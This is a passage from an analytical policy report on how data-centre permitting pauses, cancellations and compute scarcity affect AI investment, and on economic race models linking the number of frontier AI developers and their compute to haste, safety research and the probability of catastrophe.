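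The counts show that opposition is stopping more projects than it used to. Heatmap Pro found only two cancellations in 2023 and six in 2024, and Relae's count of 16 is up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Estimates of the money involved differ widely. Heatmap Pro's total for July to September 2026 is about $130 billion, twice Relae's.

A few very large projects can also dominate the totals. S&P Global reports that Data Center Watch found 20 delayed or cancelled projects worth about $100 billion in the second quarter of 2025. A year later, the number of such projects had more than doubled, but their total value had fallen by about a third.

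Some of the figures are probably too low. Heatmap News notes that only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) adds that the total leaves out some projects stalled by the pauses in Texas and New York. But the totals include plans that might have failed anyway. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies the data centre industry, found that cancellations typically happen while developers are still acquiring land or seeking zoning approval. In the cases it described from early 2026, nobody had invested in physical infrastructure.

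Of Relae's 16 cancellations, local governments refused seven, banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. The 11 refusals and bans are direct evidence that local decisions stopped projects at those sites. The withdrawals are weaker evidence, because a developer may also withdraw after losing its tenant or financing.

### Requests in a grid queue

Grid queues exaggerate planned investment even more. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, reports that Texas had about 1,800 proposed projects in its queue, with a combined demand of 474,000 MW, more than five times the state's record peak. Data centres made up about 90 per cent of it. When the state surveyed 377 companies about their plans, only 28 replied. The low response suggests that many of the others weren't close to building, though some may have wanted to keep real plans secret.

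A developer may request power at several sites and build at only one, so researchers who add up the requests will count the same data centre several times. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report an industry estimate that developers drop two thirds of their data centre power requests when utilities ask them to pay. If that happened in Texas, requests for about 142,000 MW would remain. That is more than twice the 65,000 MW of data centres now operating nationwide, so many of the remaining requests would probably fail too.

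To estimate what a pause has stopped, researchers should start with projects whose developers control the land, have paid a deposit and have a tenant. Orders for transformers or turbines are stronger evidence, because few companies would buy them for a site they didn't expect to use.

### Evidence of moving and building early

Depp argues that when a government blocks a data centre, the developer builds it elsewhere. This is plausible for AI training, which can run far from its users, but Depp gives no count of projects that moved. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some developers are turning from Germany to Belgium because of delays in connecting to the German grid. To measure relocation, researchers would have to follow each developer after a refusal and check whether it built a similar site that it had not already planned.

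Construction starts are a better guide to national investment than announcements. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports counts from satellite images:

| Period | Capacity on which construction started |
|---|---|
| April–June 2026 | 11,700 MW |
| July–September 2026 | 8,400 MW |
| October 2026 | 4,600 MW |

The summer total was 28 per cent below the spring record but 55 per cent above the summer of 2025. October was the second-biggest month on record. Local cancellations have therefore not stopped national construction from growing. This is consistent with Depp's argument, but it could also happen if every cancellation were permanent and growth in demand more than offset the loss.

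The spring record could partly reflect developers starting early to avoid new rules, since New York's legislature passed its bill in June. National figures can't show whether this happened. A better test would compare starts in states that were debating a pause with those in states that weren't.

Developers have a legal reason to start early. In some places, a developer that has spent enough money under a valid permit gains a *vested right* to finish the project even if the rules change. Mondaq reports that a company planning a 750 MW data centre in Chatham County, North Carolina, is claiming such a right. The company says it had spent more than $11 million relying on a county permit when the county adopted a moratorium.

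Projects that already have permits may also continue during a pause. In August, Texas froze approvals for data centres seeking grid connections, but according to Cleanview, Crusoe started a 450 MW building at Abilene in October.

### Chips, turbines, transformers and finance

A permit delays a project only if everything else is ready first. Suppose a data centre takes 16 months to build, as the first phase of Stargate Abilene did, and its grid connection takes 30 months, the figure Phillips-Robins and colleagues use for the United States. A one-year pause in construction would not delay the opening, provided the grid work continues, because the building would be ready after 28 months and still have to wait for power. If the developer could have its own gas turbines running in 18 months, the same pause would delay the opening by ten months.

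Turbines and transformers are in short supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that large transformers in North America take more than two years on average to arrive, and that large turbines take two to three years or more. GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, says it has sold all its production through 2028.

These shortages may delay more projects than local opposition does. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 per cent of the US data centres planned for 2026 to be late or cancelled, mainly because electrical equipment and enough power were hard to obtain (Sims 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Public opposition can make the power shortage worse by blocking new power lines and plants, so the two causes are not entirely separate.

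A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that any site with power will find customers whatever the power costs, which suggests that powered sites are scarcer than buyers. If so, a permitting delay at a site with a grid connection temporarily reduces the country's compute. If chips were the scarcest input, a pause in one state would change where companies installed them but hardly affect the total.

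Delays pose the greatest financial risk to companies that borrow. These companies often have to arrange loans before construction, and interest accumulates during a delay, so lenders may change the terms or withdraw. Hyperscalers that pay for data centres from their own profits are less exposed, though they also depend on continued demand for AI.

### Cancellations beside total spending

Heatmap News forecasts that the largest technology companies will spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Forecasts by Tom's Hardware in September ($745 billion) and by Phillips-Robins and colleagues in June ($670 billion) were lower. The three totals may cover different companies and kinds of spending.

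The $260 billion of cancelled projects equals about a third of the $800 billion, but the $800 billion is one year's spending, whereas a large campus takes several years to build and equip. If half of the cancelled projects would otherwise have gone ahead, with their spending spread evenly over four years, the loss would be about $33 billion a year, or 4 per cent of $800 billion. It would be smaller if some of the projects moved.

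Statewide pauses could have a larger effect than local refusals have had so far. Cleanview counts nine states where a governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause, and together those states have 41 per cent of the country's planned capacity. If they all paused at once, developers would compete for land and power in the remaining states, which would make relocation slower and more expensive.

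### Arguments for and against a pause

Depp argues on free-market grounds that moratoria stop good and bad projects alike. A pause adds no power plants or transformers, and it doesn't show which applicants are serious. Depp argues that deposits, minimum bills and charges for grid upgrades can identify serious applicants while construction continues. Utilities created at least 38 special tariffs for large users between 2018 and early 2026, 30 of them in the last two years, according to a study by the consultancy E3 that Depp cites. The best evidence for this approach is probably that two thirds of requests disappear when developers have to pay.

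The same study, funded by an industry group called the Data Center Coalition, found no quantitative evidence that other customers had systematically subsidised data centres in the past. E3 warned that the limited research could not predict future costs.

Supporters of a pause can also cite E3, which attributed about half of a recent rise in the price of reserve power capacity in the PJM region to growth in peak demand, mainly from data centres. This finding carries particular weight because industry funded the research. Depp also concedes that a data centre can strain a local water supply on hot days even if its yearly use looks modest.

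Timing is the better argument for pausing all approvals, since a town can charge for power and water without a pause. A data centre may operate for decades, and a developer that gets its permit before the town has written its rules may never have to follow them. Waiting therefore has value for the town as well as for the developer. Mondaq finds that many governments use moratoria to prepare permanent standards, then lift the moratoria. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) adds that some now adopt moratoria before any developer has applied.

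It is less clear how long a moratorium should last. Hill County, Texas, replaced its moratorium with a checklist for developers after two weeks, but a developer had already sued it for $100 million. A short moratorium is easier to justify than an open-ended one, because a local government needs time to write its rules and developers need to know when they can build.

If Depp is right that blocked data centres go elsewhere, a local pause costs the town investment and tax revenue but barely reduces the country's total compute. The pause would do more national harm if projects could not move, which is most likely when many states pause together or powered sites are scarce everywhere.

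### The example rule's one-year wait

For a company that owns its chips, the example rule's wait probably costs more than its charges. On the Carnegie figures, a 100 MW site loses $543 million from the delay and pays $120 million in charges, which together come to $663 million, or almost 7 per cent of its value. If the loss from delay rises in proportion to capacity, a 1,000 MW site loses $5.43 billion and pays $1.02 billion, but the loss may not rise that way because large campuses open in stages. The wait could also cost close to nothing if the grid connection takes longer than the wait and construction combined. Because the wait has a known length, developers can prepare during it instead of holding back until they learn more. Some will move to another state instead. A 100 MW site that opens there six months later than originally planned loses $353 million, so moving is worthwhile if its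 other extra costs are below $310 million. The exemption for earlier applicants could save up to $663 million, so developers have a strong reason to complete their applications before the rule takes effect. An increase in applications at that point would be poor evidence that the rule had encouraged investment.

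## Working out whether fewer rivals means less haste

If a permitting rule keeps a frontier developer out of the market, the remaining developers might take more care because they have fewer rivals. In a *race*, meaning competition with a large extra reward for arriving first, each developer has a reason to hurry and to skip safety work that takes time.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

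The argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

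Each team values building a safe AI itself at 1, a rival building one at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and one of them lowers its level by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more than losing to a rival, so the team gains *εes*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so the added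 risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by less.

The table shows the probability of disaster when *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows capabilities, *e* = 1 | Nobody knows capabilities, *e* = 0.5 | Everyone knows all capabilities, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 80% |

When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, halving the enmity between teams reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show how developers could reduce enmity by promising in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner donates half of those profits, and every team values the donations as highly as winning, the effective enmity falls by half.

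When every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team wins, and the larger its lead, the more precautions it can take and still win. Additional teams tend to narrow that lead, so the risk rises.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Only teams with low capability then take risks, and such a team is less likely to win when there are many teams. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent, but at *μ* = 1 the same change raises it from 56 to 72 per cent. The exception therefore applies where skill matters much more than cutting corners, and the risk is already low in those cases.

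### When being first is worth less, or rivals can respond

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that the first company to market doesn't always have an advantage. Later companies can copy its research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation. If those benefits are large enough, developers have little reason to sacrifice safety for speed, however many rivals they have. AI development may also have no fixed end point, in which case companies would keep competing to stay ahead and would hurry most when the gap between them is small.

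Another weakness of the 2013 model is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down when it sees a rival slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can respond to each other. Each keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good, and the more advanced firm's technology determines the danger to both. If each immediately sees when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but neither goes beyond a certain point.

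The distance between those two points depends on what a firm gains by leading. If a rival's progress cuts a firm's profit by the same percentage whatever the firm's own level, the points coincide and the second firm makes no difference. If the firms divide a fixed market, two tied firms can each still win the other's half, so they may go much further than a monopolist.

Slow detection makes matters worse. If a rival would take too long to notice that a firm had stopped, stopping may not be worthwhile, and both firms may continue until disaster. But if each firm suspects that the other might never stop, faster detection can encourage both to wait for the other to stop first.

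In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists model firms that can vary their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Two tied firms both pause if their technology is only a little ahead of safety research, and both race if it is far ahead. Both cases have two firms, so the number of firms alone can't predict how much they will hurry.

### The price of one more month

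*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much each additional rival speeds up a race. Its model covers a *takeoff period* that begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses what share of its compute to devote to research that makes its AI more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. It devotes a fixed 5 per cent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

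*Hazard* is the risk of a catastrophe per month. Some comes from using a capable model, and some from training a more capable one. Safety research reduces both. In Gan's example, a year of this research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.

Delay therefore lets firms learn more about safety before they reach each level, but it also means they spend more months using risky AI systems. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add danger, and no firm in the model would slow down. Fewer rivals can make AI safer in this way only if safety research continues during the extra time.

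A catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all of them. Let *V* be the amount by which total hazard over the takeoff period falls if every firm takes one month longer. A firm accepts another month of delay only if *V* exceeds

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*Π*/(*Π* + *NB*).

Gan calls this amount the firm's *hurdle*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of firms | 3 |
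| *r* | Fall in a firm's value from receiving it a month later | 0.25% a month |
| *κ* | How much a head start improves the odds of winning | 0.075 a month |
| *Π* | Prize for winning the commercial contest | 3 times *B* |
| *B* | What each firm is worth without the prize, if there is no catastrophe | – |

At this value of *κ*, a firm with a one-year head start has 2.5 times its rival's chance of winning.

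Suppose three equal firms are racing and one considers a month's delay. Finishing later would reduce its value by 0.25 per cent. Its chance of winning would also fall, from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent. Because the prize is worth 3*B*, that would reduce the firm's expected value of 2*B* by 0.05*B*, or 2.5 per cent. The total loss would be 2.75 per cent.

If only this firm slows down, total hazard falls by a third of *V*, because the other two carry on. The delay is worthwhile for the firm only if a third of *V* exceeds 2.75 per cent, so *V* must exceed 8.25 per cent. The firm ignores the protection its delay gives its rivals, which is why the formula has *Nr* rather than *r*. The rest of the formula is the gain from overtaking rivals.

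If a common rule delays all three firms, none falls behind the others and total hazard falls by the full *V*. The delay then benefits them once *V* exceeds 0.25 per cent, whereas the threshold for a racing firm is 33 times as high.

### Two, three and four firms

Putting two, three and four firms into the formula gives these hurdles, in per cent a month. The last three columns are Gan's results.

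| Firms | *Nr* | Gain from overtaking | Hurdle | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

When a fourth firm enters, each of the other three has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize also becomes a smaller share of the industry's total value, but this decrease is too small to cancel the effect of the extra rival.

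The benefit of losing a firm depends on how many there are. Going from three firms to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and from four to three lowers it by 6. Going from five to four changes nothing, because with four firms or five, they spend 95 per cent of their compute on capability research, the most the model allows. A single firm has a hurdle of only *r*, so it would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 per cent, the same as under a common rule.

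The results for four and five firms probably overstate the risk. In the model, these firms put 95 per cent of their compute into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, which leaves none for serving customers. They can do this because the model leaves out customer revenue during the takeoff period. Real firms need that revenue to pay for compute, so they would probably put well under 95 per cent into capability research.

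Reducing the reward for speed can lower the risk of catastrophe more than removing a firm. If a head start improved the odds half as much, three firms would face a 49 per cent probability of catastrophe, slightly less than two firms do in the main example. If speed brought no reward, the probability would be 12 per cent. If the reward remained but each firm gave full weight to the hazard from its own research, it would be 33 per cent.

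### Where the probabilities come from

These probabilities follow from assumptions rather than measurements. The 18-month takeoff period, the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe and the three firms come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The proposal gives the numbers as an example and stresses how uncertain they are. Gan assumed that three racing firms would spend half their compute on capability research, then set *κ* to produce that result. The table's three-firm row therefore repeats the model's inputs, and only the other rows' differences from it are results.

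The assumption of one half is close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The model treats firms as identical, though they clearly differ.

The size of the prize affects the results about as much as the number of firms does. In the main example, the prize is half of the industry's total value. With three firms, the probability of catastrophe would be 49 per cent if the prize were a quarter of the total value and 81 per cent if it were three quarters, which is about the same range as between two firms and four.

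Gan also tried a starting probability of 25 per cent instead of 75. A racing firm's hurdle is then 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule reduces the probability to 3.8 per cent. Even perfect coordination could therefore lower it by only 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main example. If the starting probability is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes the firms choose to spend half their compute on capability research.

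The model holds safety effort fixed, so it predicts how fast firms go but is little help in predicting how much they would choose to spend on safety. With two firms instead of three, each does safety research for 27.7 months instead of 18, but at the same 5 per cent share of compute. A firm with fewer rivals might raise or cut that share, and in some other models, competition increases safety spending.

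In Gan's companion paper on compute, the safety share can change, but a regulator chooses it for a single firm. In that paper's model, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without slowing capability research. This suggests the safety share could matter as much as the number of rivals.

Permitting rules in one country also leave foreign rivals in the race. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Gan finds that under a common rule for three firms, the probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent if delay is limited to a year and 6 per cent if it is not. Similarly, removing one domestic firm would reduce haste less if the others were mainly trying to stay ahead of a foreign one.

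### Compute and danger when a firm enters

In Gan's model, each firm keeps its own compute when another enters, so going from three firms to four adds a third to the industry's total. A capacity quota would not allow that increase. Suppose three firms use 500 MW each under a quota of 1,500 MW. If a fourth enters and all four share the quota equally, each has 375 MW.

In Gan's formula, research speed rises with the square root of compute. If each firm had a quarter less compute and kept the same share for capability research, it would work about 13 per cent more slowly and need almost 20 months for the takeoff period instead of 18. The fourth firm would give the others a stronger reason to hurry but leave them less compute to do it with, and Gan's table leaves out the loss of compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model a fixed pool of resources directly and, as Gan notes, find that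 dividing it among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

The model also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of firms, so with four firms, each one's research carries a quarter of the hazard. This assumption is reasonable if a new firm mostly does work that others would have done, but less so if every firm that trains a frontier AI model creates a separate chance of losing control.

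Gan therefore tried a fixed hazard for each firm, which keeps the *Nr* part of the hurdle at 0.75 per cent a month. The gain from overtaking is greatest with three firms, because with more firms the prize becomes too small a part of each firm's expected value.

| Firms | Hurdle, fixed total hazard | Hurdle, fixed hazard for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
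| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

With a fixed hazard for each firm, firms may slow down slightly when a fourth or fifth enters. Total risk still rises, because the slowdown offsets only part of the hazard the new firm adds. Without this slowdown, going from three firms to four would raise total hazard by a third and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 84 per cent. Gan finds that total risk rises with each additional firm from one to five in the calibrated cases, but doesn't prove that it always would.

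The choice between these assumptions depends on what happens to the developer that a permitting rule excludes. If it never trains a frontier model, one source of danger disappears, but if its staff and compute go to its rivals, most of the danger may remain.

Permitting rules are more likely to slow a developer than to remove it. If one of the three firms cut capability research to 5 per cent of its compute, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 44 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 65 per cent. If all three cut to 5 per cent, that probability would be 40 per cent. A rule that slows one firm therefore achieves about 28 per cent of the risk reduction that the same limit on all three would.

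### Why a safety requirement can speed up the race

A government could also leave the number of firms alone and require each to spend more of its compute on safety research. Gan calculated the effect for three racing firms:

| Required safety share | Capability research | Left for customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% |
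| 25% | 75.0% | 0% | 53.6% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent reduces the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points. The firms partly undo this benefit by racing faster. Safety research has made each level of capability less dangerous, so waiting another month reduces the danger by less and is less often worthwhile.

Gan's formulas imply that the probability would have fallen to about 46 per cent if the firms had kept capability research at 50 per cent. The faster race therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the gain. Since most of the gain remains, the result is a weak argument against requiring safety research and a better one for also limiting speed.

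The real offset could be smaller. The firms again serve no customers, because they put 25 per cent of their compute into safety and 75 per cent into capability research. A firm that needs revenue couldn't move all of its customers' compute into research. Gan also assumes that the firms spend the required share on safety, but a real firm might label ordinary capability research as safety work.

The AI Futures Project suggests preventing the speed-up by requiring firms to use at least 25 per cent of their compute for published safety research and at least 70 per cent for outside customers. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, however strong the reason to hurry. Publishing the safety work would also discourage firms from hiding capability research in it, because competitors could use the results. To check how a firm uses its compute, auditors would need access to its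 systems, which ordinary construction and grid permits don't provide.

### What the example rule does to haste

The example rule would hardly reduce haste by cutting the number of frontier developers, because its $20 million review has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of keeping one out. Even if that left two firms instead of three, the change with the largest effect in Gan's table, the expected reduction in the probability of catastrophe would be about 0.07 percentage points. The one-year wait could matter more, because earlier applicants are exempt from it. Suppose two of three firms are exempt and the wait makes the third finish a full year late. By Gan's formula, the third firm's chance of winning falls from 33 to 17 per cent, but the hurdle for the exempt firms falls only from 8.3 to about 8.0 per cent a month, compared with 5.0 if the third firm weren't in the race. The exempt firms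 would therefore be much more likely to win, but they would hurry almost as much as before.

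## Working out whether scarcer compute cuts speed or safety

A permitting rule can change how much compute each firm has as well as how many rivals it faces. A developer with less compute has to cut back on something. The rule may reduce the danger if the developer trains its next model more slowly, but may increase it if the developer cuts testing and safety research.

### The number of firms and the compute of each

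Permitting rules that make building more expensive can either raise or lower the amount of compute each remaining firm has. Suppose three developers use 500 MW each. If a fixed entry cost keeps one out and the other two take over its compute, they have 750 MW each. If a per-megawatt charge instead makes all three use a tenth less, they have 450 MW each.

A large enough charge would drive out the weakest developer, which gives the others less reason to hurry. It would also make their compute more expensive, which might lead them to cut safety research. The net effect on safety depends on which of these effects is larger.

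### When more firms share a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the probability of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

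When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and *conditional catastrophe risk*, the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds AGI, rises. This result accounts for both the extra rivals and the smaller share of resources left for each firm.

The National Bureau of Economic Research published the paper and generally limits the full text to subscribers. The public abstract and the account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, give the results without the equations or proofs, so they don't show how much the results depend on the assumptions.

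An earlier model by one of the three economists, Polborn (2025), gives a different result about the number of firms. In that model, the danger arises because there are at least two competitors, but additional competitors make everyone less reckless. A permit that reduced the number of developers from four to three would make the race more dangerous. Whether fewer firms are safer therefore depends on the kind of race, even before considering compute.

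### The critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner in expectation, but the effect on conditional risk depends on how many firms there are. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they race even though they expect to lose by achieving it.

This can be rational for each firm, as an invented example shows. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a firm 100, whether or not it had joined the race, and winning safely would earn it 40. If the firm stays out, its rivals still race and the probability of catastrophe is 30 per cent, so it expects to lose 30. If it joins, that probability rises to 35 per cent, but the firm has a one in four chance of winning. It then expects to lose 35 and gain 6.5 (0.65 × 0.25 × 40). The net loss of 28.5 is smaller than 30, so it joins. Even a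 firm certain to win would expect to lose 9 (35 − 0.65 × 40).

According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do safety work while also developing faster. Above the critical number of firms, the effect reverses and extra resources increase conditional risk. Scarcer compute therefore makes AGI more dangerous in a race between few firms and less dangerous in a race between many.

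Neither public source gives the critical number of firms, so the five leading developers could be above or below it. That number presumably depends on the size of the prize and the harm a catastrophe would do, both of which are hard to measure. A regulator therefore can't predict the effect of a compute limit from the number of firms alone.

Another model suggests that knowing the size of the harm would not make firms delay deployment. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every firm equally, whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out, however large it is, when a firm compares deploying now with deploying later. This is plausible if a firm thinks its rivals will take the same risk whatever it does. But if its own care can noticeably lower the total risk, a larger potential catastrophe gives it a reason to be more careful.

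### When compute costs more

Many permitting rules raise the price of compute instead of rationing it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what developers do in response. Each developer buys compute at a given price and uses an amount *x* for safety and an amount *y* for performance. These produce

performance *p* = *B* × *y*^β and safety *s* = *A* × *x*^α / *p*^θ.

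Here *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. If θ is zero, performance makes no difference to safety. The exponent can be negative when customers only want safe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

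Safety *s* is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner earns 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer loses an amount *d* if there is a disaster. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently, while in another version only the winner can.

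The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues solve them numerically. They start with a guess at each developer's choices, find each one's best response to the others, and repeat until no developer changes its choices. They then check each claim at many combinations of values, so the claims describe patterns in the cases they tested and are not proven to hold generally. The number of developers is fixed, so the model covers the price of compute but not new developers entering the market.

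Their main result is that a higher compute price makes identical developers safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer halves both kinds of compute. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19 per cent, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16 per cent, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of having a weaker system to make safe.

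Jensen and colleagues find that the effect of scarcer compute depends on the technology, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it depends on the number of firms. A regulator who relies on only one of these results could get the direction of the effect wrong.

There is little evidence on which side of the threshold current AI falls. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely. But they cite a 2022 experiment in which, as models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. Those models were far weaker than today's, and harmless answers are only one part of safety.

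### A price rise compared with a third developer

The formulas also allow a rough comparison between more expensive compute and an extra firm. The next table applies them to invented values, so its figures are not results reported by Jensen and colleagues. Two identical developers each start with a 90 per cent chance of causing no disaster, α and β are 0.5, and *d* is half the prize.

| Situation | Chance of no disaster, θ = 0.5 | Chance of no disaster, θ = 1.5 |
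|---|---|---|
| Two developers, original price | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Two developers, compute price doubles | 79.0% | 82.1% |
| Three developers, original price | 71.5% | 72.5% |

In this example, adding a third developer changes the chance of safety at least four times as much as doubling the compute price does, mainly because the third developer could also cause a disaster. If only the winner could cause one, adding a developer would lower the chance of safety by just over 1 percentage point, which is roughly the size of the effect of doubling the price. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether every frontier developer creates a separate risk.

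Safety budgets are a misleading guide to the risk of disaster. When the price of compute doubles, each developer buys about half as much of it for safety, whether θ is 0.5 or 1.5. If θ is 0.5, the developer spends 8 per cent more on safety yet the chance of disaster rises, while if θ is 1.5, it spends 5 per cent less and the chance falls. Researchers who saw safety budgets grow after a new permitting charge could easily conclude that the charge had made AI safer when it had only made safety research more expensive.

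### Why helping a slightly safer firm can do harm

If expensive compute can make developers less safe, a government might want to subsidise compute for the most careful developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to any single developer makes a disaster very unlikely. The subsidised developer's rivals can barely compete, so it can win without hurrying and spend heavily on safety. This result assumes that developers care about performance only as a way to win. A developer that also wanted to reach advanced AI sooner for its own sake might hurry even with the subsidy.

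Smaller subsidies can backfire, because the rival may cut its safety work to keep up. Suppose a careful developer has a 90 per cent chance of causing no disaster and its rival has an 80 per cent chance, so the chance that neither causes one is 72 per cent. If a subsidy raises the careful developer's chance to 91 per cent but the rival's response lowers its own to 75 per cent, the chance that neither causes a disaster falls to 68 per cent.

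The results also depend on what makes a developer careful. In one set of tests, careful developers believe that safety takes more work. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is better if its rival is far more optimistic, but it often reduces safety if their beliefs are close. When every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful one isn't always better, even if their beliefs differ greatly.

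In other tests, the careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does. Subsidising the rival is then often safer, because the rival gains a lead and feels less pressure to cut corners, while the careful developer won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. In an example where the careful developer expected to lose twice as much, subsidising the rival was safer at every value of θ tested. When safety research was more productive and performance research less productive, subsidising the careful developer was better at high values of θ.

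Permitting rules can create similar differences without any subsidy. If a state exempts one developer's sites from a charge, that developer gets cheaper compute than its rivals. If the exemption gives it only a modest advantage, the race may stay close and push its rivals to spend less on safety, even if the developer is more careful than they are.

### Taking compute from customers

A developer that loses compute can cut the compute it uses to serve customers instead of giving up speed or safety. Suppose it divides 100 units of compute as Gan's firms do, with 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. If it then loses 25 units, it could keep both kinds of research intact by cutting the customers' share from 45 units to 20.

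In the companion paper on compute, Gan finds that as customers lose more compute, each further unit lost harms them more, so a regulator that sets aside more compute for safety should take more of it from capability research. A developer making this choice itself would also consider the lost revenue, and may cut research before it cuts the compute that serves customers.

Gan's assumptions about safety research differ from those of Jensen and colleagues, and these assumptions largely determine the effect of scarcer compute in each analysis. Gan assumes that progress in safety depends on the share of compute safety research receives, not the amount. If total compute halves and the shares stay the same, capability research slows by about 29 per cent while safety research continues at the same pace, so each level of capability arrives with more safety knowledge. Jensen and colleagues assume that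 halving the compute for safety directly reduces safety.

The effect of scarcer compute on safety probably depends on the kind of safety work. A shortage would hardly slow reviews of security procedures, which take little compute, but testing how a frontier model behaves over thousands of long tasks takes a lot. A compute limit is more likely to improve safety if most useful safety research depends more on skilled people and access to models than on chips.

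### Later arrival and lower conditional risk

A rule can delay a dangerous system without making it safer. Suppose developers have an 80 per cent chance of building the system by 2030, and the system, if built, has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of a catastrophe by 2030 is then 16 per cent. If a compute limit halves the chance of building the system by then but raises the risk if it is built to 25 per cent, the risk by 2030 falls to 10 per cent. But if developers would eventually build the system with or without the limit, the limit raises the total risk from 20 to 25 per cent.

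The delay may still be worth having, because people spend more years without the danger and governments have more time to prepare. Studies should count these benefits separately from any change in conditional risk, because measuring risk only up to a certain date combines the two.

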